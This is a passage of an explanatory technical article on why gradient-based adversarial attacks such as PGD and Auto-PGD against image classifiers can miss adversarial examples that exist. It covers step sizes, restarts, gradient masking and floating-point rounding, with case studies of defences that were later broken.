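# Why gradient-based attacks on neural networks miss adversarial examples that exist, and how to detect it

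## What a gradient-based attack does and what its failure can mean

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defences, which change the network, its training or its inputs and are meant to make adversarial examples rarer or impossible. Researchers test a defence by attacking it, usually with a gradient-based attack, which computes how the network's error changes with each input value and then moves the input in the direction that increases the error.

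If the attack finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust at that input. If it finds nothing, either the network is robust there or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*). Published work has often wrongly concluded that the network was robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one year of a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had hampered the attacks without removing the adversarial examples, and better attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

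### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image stored as pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, z₁ to z_k, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. This loss is near zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

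Many attacks maximise the negative of the margin instead. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. With two classes, the choice of loss hardly affects where the maximum lies, because the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−margin)) and the two losses rise together. With three classes, a correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. For example, if the correct class has logit 1.0 and the other two have 0.9 each, the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 1.03. If the other logits are 1.1 and −5, the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.75. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a similar example of a three-class network where the input that maximises the loss is still classified correctly.

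The attacker also needs a limit, or the task becomes trivial. A norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make in the chosen norm; for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 per colour value. An adversarial example is then an input within distance ε of a correctly classified input that the model classifies wrongly. (Some papers drop the condition that the original be classified correctly.)

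These norms only roughly measure what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is nearly invisible but produces a large ℓ2 distance (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the setting is highly limited, but defends it because it is well defined and because a model that fails against such a narrow attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one.

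Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack has full access to the model, its gradients and any defence around it. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or attacks a different model in the hope that the adversarial examples it finds also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues insist on evaluating defences in the white-box setting. They follow a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, that the designer of a system should assume the adversary knows how it works.

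Robust accuracy, the main metric in this field, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Every adversarial example the attack misses makes this figure too high, so it is an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack. It depends on the attack as well as the model, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes it as particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation.

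### One step and many steps

The simplest gradient-based attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moving each input value up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. This is the best possible move if the loss is a linear function of the input, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it because they thought neural networks behave nearly linearly over short distances. Although the method takes little computation, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

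Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves the point back into the budget if the step has left it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original, and for images also to the range from 0 to 1. The name includes "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times.

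A toy classifier with two input values shows both attacks at work. Let its margin be

m(x) = 0.2 + 2(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5)

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.2, so the prediction is correct. If the loss is −m, its gradient is (−2, 1) everywhere, so lowering x₁ or raising x₂ raises the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM moves straight to (0.4, 0.6), which is an adversarial example because the margin there is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1. PGD with a step size of 0.04, started at the original input, moves first to (0.46, 0.54), where the margin is 0.08, and then to (0.42, 0.58), where the margin is −0.04 and the prediction is already wrong. The third step goes to (0.38, 0.62), outside the budget, and the projection brings it back to (0.4, 0.6).

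With the budget halved to 0.05, the best point either attack can reach is (0.45, 0.55). The margin there is still +0.05, so both attacks fail.

In this case the attack's failure proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. The gradient is the same everywhere, so no point in the allowed square has a lower margin than the one the attack reached. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst ℓ∞ change shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here that sum is 3, so the margin can fall by at most 0.15 at this budget, and no adversarial example exists until ε exceeds 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

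A deep network offers no such guarantee, because its gradient differs from place to place and describes only the immediate surroundings of the point where the attack computes it. One extra component is enough to break the argument. Add to the toy classifier a single rectified linear unit, the commonest building block of modern networks, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through:

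m′(x) = m(x) − 10 · max(0, x₁ − 0.52)

At (0.5, 0.5) the unit is off, so the margin and the gradient are the same as before. PGD from that point follows the same path to (0.45, 0.55) and ends with the same margin of +0.05. But at (0.55, 0.55), also within the budget, the margin is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.05, so that point is an adversarial example. To reach it, the attack would have had to increase x₁ instead of decreasing it. One cannot tell the two cases apart from the log of the run. PGD from a random starting point would find the example about three times in ten, because the gradient with respect to x₁ reverses beyond x₁ = 0.52. In two dimensions one could also check a grid of points, but that is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

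The same thing happens in trained networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, at ε = 0.1. An exact solver, which searches every allowed change instead of following gradients, then found one that changed the prediction to a two. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), an exact solver run on whole test sets found an adversarial example for every image where PGD had found one, and for some where PGD had failed.

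Mądry and colleagues, however, found that when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on the gradients of the loss would do much better. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the defence that Mądry and colleagues had proposed, and did not overturn its claims. Still, tight clustering mainly shows that repeating the same search on those networks is unlikely to help. It is weaker evidence about regions that the search never enters, and Mądry and colleagues say they cannot exclude isolated points with much higher loss.

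### Why one success outweighs many failures

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A single adversarial example refutes the claim that a network is robust at that input, but failing to find one, even after a long search, does not prove the claim.

Random testing can't reliably find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attack is far more efficient because it searches specifically for inputs that cause failures, but it can still miss them.

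Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. If the proof contains an error, the theorem may still be true, but nobody has yet given a reason to believe it. In the same way, a defence tested only with a weak attack may be robust, but the test is not good evidence that it is. On this view, we should start by assuming that any new defence is not robust, and a critic can reject the evidence for it without breaking the defence.

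Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned the asymmetry into a formula. Let L be the true adversarial risk, meaning the average over inputs of the highest loss anywhere within the budget, and let L̂ be the average loss that a particular attack achieves. Their name for the gap is the model's obscurity to that attack:

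obscurity = L − L̂

The gap is never negative, because measured adversarial risk can be too low but never too high. Average loss on a random test set, by contrast, is an unbiased estimate and can err in either direction. Nobody can normally compute L for a deep network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. Uesato and colleagues used attacks that need no gradients and found large gaps. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. It fell from 75% to zero for a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains the network on examples generated by PGD, it stayed close to the original 47%.

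For some networks, the true robust accuracy can also be bounded from below, which narrows the range it can lie in. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) took networks trained to be provably robust and compared their accuracy under PGD with a mathematically guaranteed minimum. Repairing PGD changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and, at best, brought it within 0.46 points of the guarantee. Such guarantees are hard to compute for large networks.

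### Where each step can fail

PGD and related attacks have the same basic structure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents this structure as a general algorithm and traces known failures to particular lines of it. The version that maximises a loss is as follows.

1. Pick a starting point: the original input, a randomly shifted copy, or even an input from another class. A poor start can leave every later step heading away from the adversarial example, as with the extra unit above.
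2. Pick the model to attack: the target itself or, where the target has no usable gradient, a surrogate. An input that fools the surrogate may not fool the target.
3. Pick a loss. It may be flat where the attack starts, or reach its maximum at an input that the model still classifies correctly.
4. Compute the gradient. It may be zero or undefined, or mostly noise if the model makes random choices.
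5. Take a step, and repeat for a set number of steps. Too few or too small, and the run ends before it gets anywhere; too large, and it jumps past what it is looking for.
6. Project the point back into the budget. With steps that stay large, repeated projection can make the attack bounce between the edges of the allowed region without ever reaching a corner.
7. Return the best point on the attack path, the sequence of inputs visited. Code that returns the last point instead may throw away an adversarial example that it had already found.

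Pintor and colleagues found the last fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. They also propose six indicators, computed mostly from the attack's own run, that flag such faults. The fourth step has two standard repairs. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real component in the forward pass and a differentiable substitute in the backward pass, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over the model's random choices.

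### Attack failure, gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Writers often use these terms interchangeably. Attack failure is the event in which an attack returns no adversarial example although one exists within the budget. Any of the seven steps can cause it, including steps that don't involve the model.

A model has gradient masking when its gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One such model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example and so has no gradient to follow. The paper also tested defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that flattens its gradients near the training data. FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients,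 but succeeded when it used those of a substitute network, trained to imitate the distilled one by querying it. The distilled network therefore still had adversarial examples that its own gradients did not lead to.

Obfuscated gradients are the special case of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term to separate such defences from networks that learn misleading gradients during training. They distinguish gradients that a component makes nonexistent or incorrect, gradients that vary with the model's random choices, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. The line between obfuscated gradients and other masking is not sharp, because they also count unintended numerical problems. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes gradient masking that nobody had built in as a defence. Its classifiers of marks on ballots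 often became so confident in training that their outputs reached exactly 0 and 1, and limited floating-point precision then made the gradients zero.

An attack can also fail on a model whose gradients are sound. Pintor and colleagues re-ran the evaluation of a defence that combines several networks, which its designers had tested with only 10 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy on 100 test images was 48% with 10 steps and zero with 100. Neither of the two indicators for unusable gradients was triggered, and the only fix was to run the attack for longer. In the same set of experiments, an adversarially trained network also had a robust accuracy of 48%, but after a 100-step attack that had converged.

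Conversely, a model with masked gradients may still be vulnerable to attacks that do not use its gradients, so researchers use such attacks to look for masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. The comparison pointed to masking in one type of model, labelled Laplace RFC. SPSA did worse than PGD on the others, which the paper presents as confirmation that their gradients are not masked. A gradient-free attack that beats PGD is good evidence of masking, but the paper's inference is too strong, because SPSA was run with 16 or 32 random samples per estimate and may simply have been a weak attack.

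## Step size, number of steps and restarts

PGD has three main settings: step size, number of steps, and number of starting points. Non-convergence is attack failure caused by these settings. With more steps, a different step size, or other starting points, the attack would have found an adversarial example using the same loss and gradients.

### How a search stops short

The linear toy classifier from the previous section has a margin of 0.2 at the original input, and the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Each PGD step of size α lowers the margin by 3α. With α = 0.01, the prediction flips at the seventh step. A five-step attack ends with a margin of +0.05 and finds no adversarial example, although the gradient pointed toward adversarial examples at every step.

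Multiplying the number of steps N by the step size α catches the worst cases, because an attack can move an input value by at most Nα. If Nα is smaller than ε, an attack that starts at the original input cannot reach the edge of the budget, where the loss is highest if it is close to linear. An attack that starts at a random point may have to move a value by up to 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. A run can pass this check and still be too short, because on a curved loss surface the gradient changes sign along the way. For example, a value that moves up nine times and down once ends only eight steps from where it started.

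Steps can also be too long. Suppose that only one input value matters, that d is its change from the original, and that the margin is

m(d) = 10 · |d − 0.03| − 0.05

The prediction is wrong only between d = 0.025 and d = 0.035. From d = 0, PGD with a step size of 0.02 moves to 0.02, then to 0.04, and keeps alternating between these two points. The margin is +0.05 at both, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches d = 0.03 at the third step.

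Adding steps at a fixed step size often does not help, because a sign step has the same length whether the loss peak is near or far, so the attack keeps jumping over anything narrower than its step. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robustly trained networks, at seven fixed step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. At every step size, the runs tended to level off at a lower loss than an attack with an adjustable step size reached. They point out that the number of steps is therefore a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

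The starting point matters because PGD climbs towards a nearby maximum of the loss, and another start may lead to a higher one. If a single random start succeeds with probability p, then n independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the toy network with the extra unit, p was about 0.3, so ten starts miss the adversarial example less than 3% of the time. If p is 0.001, ten starts miss it 99% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 starts to reduce that to 5%. Restarts don't help an attack that always begins at the original input, because on a deterministic network it repeats the same run.

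### Ten steps against an ensemble

Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trained three networks together and rewarded them for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong classes. This was meant to make an input that fools one network less likely to fool the others. On CIFAR-10, they reported accuracy under PGD of 48.4% at ε = 0.01 and 30.4% at ε = 0.02.

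Their PGD took ten steps of ε/10, which add up to exactly ε. A value that starts at its original therefore reaches the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. But PGD starts from a random point, so on average half of the values start on the opposite side of the original from the edge they need to move toward. Those values are more than ε from that edge, so ten steps cannot reach it.

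The paper also tested two variants of PGD, BIM, which starts at the original input, and MIM, which adds momentum. Both used ten steps of the same size as PGD's. At ε = 0.01, accuracy was 46.6% under BIM and 52.1% under MIM. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke this defence and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They argue that the three attacks provide little independent confirmation because they are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

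Two odd results made them suspect, correctly, that the attacks had not converged, although the original results only partly support each one. The first was that BIM tended to beat PGD, although PGD's random start usually helps. In the original results for the full defence, this is true on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, but not at 0.02 or on MNIST. The second was that the ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained model, at 30.4% against 27.8%, but those figures come from different attacks. When both models faced the same attack, the ensemble was ahead under BIM (31.0% against 27.8%), MIM and FGSM, but behind under PGD (30.4% against 32.8%).

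They then took the released code and weights and strengthened the attack in stages, at ε = 0.01:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

Tripling the step size required no extra computation and removed 22 of the 48 points. Adding steps beyond 250 changed nothing, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that PGD had converged. It probably had, but every remaining image still had an adversarial example within the budget. The B&B attack, named after Brendel and Bethge, found the last of these examples. It starts at a misclassified image far from the original and follows the boundary between right and wrong predictions back towards the original.

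The re-run by Pintor and colleagues, in which 100 steps brought the accuracy from 48% to zero, used a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.003. Ten such steps cover at most 0.030, so without a random start the attack could not have reached the edge of the budget even if every gradient had pointed the same way. The missing 0.001 matters little by itself, but an input value that steps backward once ends only 0.024 from where it started. Pintor and colleagues describe these settings as following the original evaluation, but the original used budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 and scaled its steps to match. The 48% figures from the two evaluations therefore agree by coincidence. Adding steps at a fixed size worked here because the attack had not moved far enough and was not overshooting.

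### Logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed a different change to training, a penalty that pushes the network to give similar logits to a pair of inputs. Adversarial logit pairing uses an image and an adversarial version of it, while clean logit pairing uses two unaltered images and takes much less computation to train. They also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They claimed 27.9% accuracy for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack was targeted, meaning it had to make the network output one particular wrong class, chosen at random.

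Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with the evaluation code released by the defence's designers. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy substantially. They then wrote their own standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The targeted attack reduced the accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time, while the untargeted attack reduced the accuracy to 0.1%. In individual runs, the loss on the logit-paired network climbed to the point of misclassification but took more steps than on an undefended network, so the defence had slowed the search without making the network more robust.

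The designers accepted this result for the released models, however, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in their own paper came from other, unreleased models. The evaluation therefore refutes the claim for the released models but does not test the original 27.9%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined all three methods and varied the settings systematically. Kannan and colleagues had not released any models for clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so they trained their own. They first searched a grid of step sizes and numbers of steps, then ran the better settings from many random starts and counted an image as robust only if every start failed. Each figure is the robust accuracy on 1,000 test images:

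| Dataset and training method | Default PGD, one start | More and longer steps, one start | The same, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
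| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

On MNIST the budget was 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55. Thirty steps were enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget, so this attack could move far enough, unlike the one on the ensemble. The better settings were 200 steps of 50, each almost two-thirds of the budget. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing and squeezing can produce many local maxima. The longer steps probably helped because they could jump between maxima, while short steps stayed at the nearest one.

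The rest of the effect came from restarts. The results in the last column used 10,000 starts per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. For the MNIST networks, this required up to two million gradient computations per image. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for several images. With ten classes, any loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, only a small share of the starts exceeded this threshold. On Mądry and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the final losses had clustered tightly.

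The attack settings also changed which method looked best. Under the default attack on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had the highest robust accuracy of any network compared, including the adversarially trained ones, but under the strongest attack its accuracy was close to zero. Adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to help on both datasets under the default attack, but did slight harm under the strongest one. Comparing two defences with the same weak attack can therefore rank them wrongly, because the attack may be much weaker against one of them.

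On CIFAR-10, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on clean images still had 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, 3.4 points more than the better of two adversarially trained networks. The model that the method's designers had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real robustness or whether the loss surface is still too hard to search. Their doubt is reasonable, because 10,000 restarts had lowered one network's accuracy by 34 points.

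### Steps without the sign

Standard ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same length. If the attacker leaves out the sign and steps along the raw gradient, the length of the step depends on the size of the gradient:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) )

An attack that takes steps proportional to the cross-entropy gradient stalls where the network is confident. For two classes, this gradient equals the gradient of the negative margin times (1 − p_y). If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99999, the cross-entropy gradient is 100,000 times smaller than the margin gradient. It still points in the right direction, but the attack barely moves.

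*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, on the theory that natural images have two properties that are hard to fake together. Random noise hardly changes the network's prediction on them, yet a gradient-based attack can change it in a few steps. The detector therefore adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures how much the output changes, then runs its own attack on the input and counts the steps until the label flips. It rejects the input if either measurement is too high. Against an attacker who knew the detector and had a large perturbation budget of 0.1, the paper reports that it caught at least 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet, while wrongly rejecting 20% of natural ones.

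In one of the paper's tests at that budget, PGD succeeded only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy but more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. The two rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the gap, read the code and found that its PGD did not normalise the gradient, either by taking its sign or in any other way. The cross-entropy gradient often had a length of 10⁻⁵ or less where the network was confident and could be as large as 1 where it was not. The gradient of the margin loss tended to vary by no more than a factor of ten, which explains why the margin loss did so much better.

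Pintor and colleagues re-ran the attack with a step size of 0.01, 50 steps and a budget of 0.031. If the attack uses the raw gradient and the gradient for an input value stays at 10⁻⁵, each step moves that value by 10⁻⁷, and all 50 steps cover about one six-thousandth of the budget. With the gradient's sign, four steps reach the edge of the budget. In their re-run, which kept only one part of the detector, robust accuracy was 77% without the sign and 1% with it. They also doubled the number of steps when they added the sign, but doubling the steps alone would have changed little where gradients are this small. They found that the evaluation of another detector, deep neural rejection, also omitted the sign. There, more steps and a loss that steered the attack away from the rejection class lowered the accuracy from 75% to 3%.

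It is less clear how much the missing sign distorted the published figures. Yu and colleagues write that all their attacks used Adam, an optimiser that divides each value's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes and so largely makes up for small gradients. This conflicts with the plain gradient steps that Tramèr and colleagues describe. The designers replied only that they had meant PGD to have no sign operation.

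The omission also affected the defence, because the detector counts the steps of its own internal attack, which didn't take the sign of the gradient either. The count was meant to measure how far an input is from the nearest wrong prediction. Without the sign, an input close to a wrong prediction can still need many steps if the network is confident about it. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have been stronger if it had used standard PGD internally.

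They broke the defence with a simpler attack instead of repairing its complicated one, which combined four losses. They ran 100 steps of PGD, using the sign of the gradient, to get a confidently misclassified image, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. Their first version tried 1,000 points on the line and sometimes failed because the right point lay less than one ten-thousandth of the way along. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval, found such points. Accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

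### Auto-PGD

No single step size suits every network, and tuning it by hand for each new defence is slow and easy to neglect. Croce and Hein therefore designed Auto-PGD, which starts with very long steps and shortens them when progress stops, so the user chooses only the total number of steps.

1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step. For an ℓ∞ budget, a sign step of this length carries every value to one end of its allowed range, wherever it started.
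2. From then on, compute an ordinary PGD step from the current point xᵏ, and call its end point z. Then mix it with the previous move:

   xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + 0.75 · (z − xᵏ) + 0.25 · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) )

The last term is the momentum, which keeps the long early steps from changing direction too abruptly. The new step has a weight of 0.75.
3. Record the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left η unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since then.
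5. After halving η, continue from the recorded point instead of the current one.

The second condition for halving the step size detects cycles. An attack can raise the loss on most of its steps, lose all the gains in one bad step, and repeat this without ever exceeding its best loss. In the one-value example above, the attack alternated between two points with the same margin, so the rule on the share of successful steps would already apply. Ignoring momentum, a halved step would then take the attack from 0.02 to the adversarial example at 0.03.

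The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of steps. The first comes at 22%. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6 points. For 100 steps, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves η at each of the first seven checkpoints, it ends with steps of ε/64. In a 1,000-step run, the first phase of long steps lasts 220 steps. Adding steps therefore stretches the whole schedule, so the loss in a longer Auto-PGD run rises more slowly at first and finishes higher than in a short one.

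Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every attack the same number of steps. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 networks with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss, and on 35 with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a rescaled margin that they introduced. This comparison is demanding because the best PGD version could differ from network to network.

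On average, Auto-PGD was only modestly stronger than the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version. With the margin loss, the figures were 49.46% and 50.42%. Changing the loss therefore lowered robust accuracy about five times as much on these networks as changing the step rule. Auto-PGD is more useful for avoiding very bad settings than for improving on good ones.

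Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks with masked gradients, where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein do not explain this in detail, but Auto-PGD's design may be the reason. On a jagged loss surface, few steps reliably raise the loss, so Auto-PGD halves its step size and searches only near the best point it has found. PGD with a fixed step of 2ε keeps jumping across the whole perturbation budget, somewhat like a random search. Attacks on the MNIST networks with logit squeezing also needed unusually long steps.

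Many restarts can still match a better step rule, but they take more computation. Croce and Hein included two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and ran it on 49 published models. They measured lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. That model's designers had already run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starts, and the two results differed by 0.03 percentage points. Yao and colleagues later automated more of the tuning with Adaptive AutoAttack, which also tries different attacks and losses. Pintor and colleagues say it finds somewhat more adversarial examples than AutoAttack but takes much more computation.

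Automatic step sizes cannot make up for a bad loss. When Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the diverse ensemble, robust accuracy fell to zero with both cross-entropy and DLR. On their version of Yu and colleagues' detector, it fell to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with DLR, because the DLR attack could not get its images past the rejection rule.

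## Loss functions whose gradient vanishes or misleads

Even a well-tuned attack fails if the gradient of its loss vanishes or leads away from the adversarial examples. Cross-entropy, the most common loss in attacks, has both problems on very confident networks. Other losses avoid vanishing gradients but don't always avoid misleading ones.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

With the softmax written out, the cross-entropy for the correct class y is

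L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its gradient with respect to the input, as Croce and Hein write it, is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

Following this gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability. The probabilities sum to one, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other p_i, and the two parts combine into

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

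Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and a logit gap of m, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5, 0.000045 at a gap of 10 and about two billionths at a gap of 20.

In exact arithmetic, the loss gradient of a two-class model shrinks without changing direction, so PGD with sign steps works as well with a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ as with one of 1. Taking the sign doesn't help once floating-point rounding has set the whole gradient to zero, or has removed one part of it and left the other.

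### What rounding does to it

Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits. It can store 10⁻²⁰, but it rounds 1 + 10⁻²⁰ to 1. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax, so with two classes it computes the probabilities as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the correct class and e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the wrong one, where m is the gap between their logits. As m grows, rounding removes first one part of the gradient and then the other.

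When the gap exceeds about 16.6 (24 ln 2), the denominator rounds to 1. The computed p_y is then exactly 1, so 1 − p_y is zero and the term for the correct class disappears. The term for the wrong class remains because its probability is still non-zero.

Above a gap of about 104, e⁻ᵐ itself rounds to zero and the second term disappears too. The limit is this high because single precision can represent numbers below about 10⁻³⁸, called subnormal numbers, by storing them with fewer digits. Some software and hardware replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time, which lowers the limit to about 87.

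| Logit gap | Computed gradient | Effect on PGD with sign steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Both terms | Right direction, however small the gradient |
| About 17 to 104 (or 87) | Only the wrong class's term | Full-length steps, possibly in the wrong direction |
| Above that | Zero | No movement |

As an example of the middle row, suppose that only one input value matters, and let d be its change from the original. Let the logit of the correct class be 20 + 300d and the other logit 100d. The margin is then 20 + 200d, so within a budget of 0.15, every d below −0.1 gives an adversarial example. The exact gradient of the loss at d = 0 is (100 − 300) times the probability of the wrong class, which is negative, so PGD should lower d. In single precision, the 300 term drops out and the gradient becomes positive. PGD then raises d to +0.15, where the margin is 50. The computed loss is exactly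 zero at every step, so the log doesn't show that the attack is moving the wrong way.

The gradient has the wrong sign for an input value if changing that value moves both logits in the same direction and moves the correct class's logit faster. For other values, the sign is correct even without the first term. PGD may therefore still partly succeed against a network with gaps in this range, which makes the fault harder to notice than a zero gradient.

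### Defensive distillation

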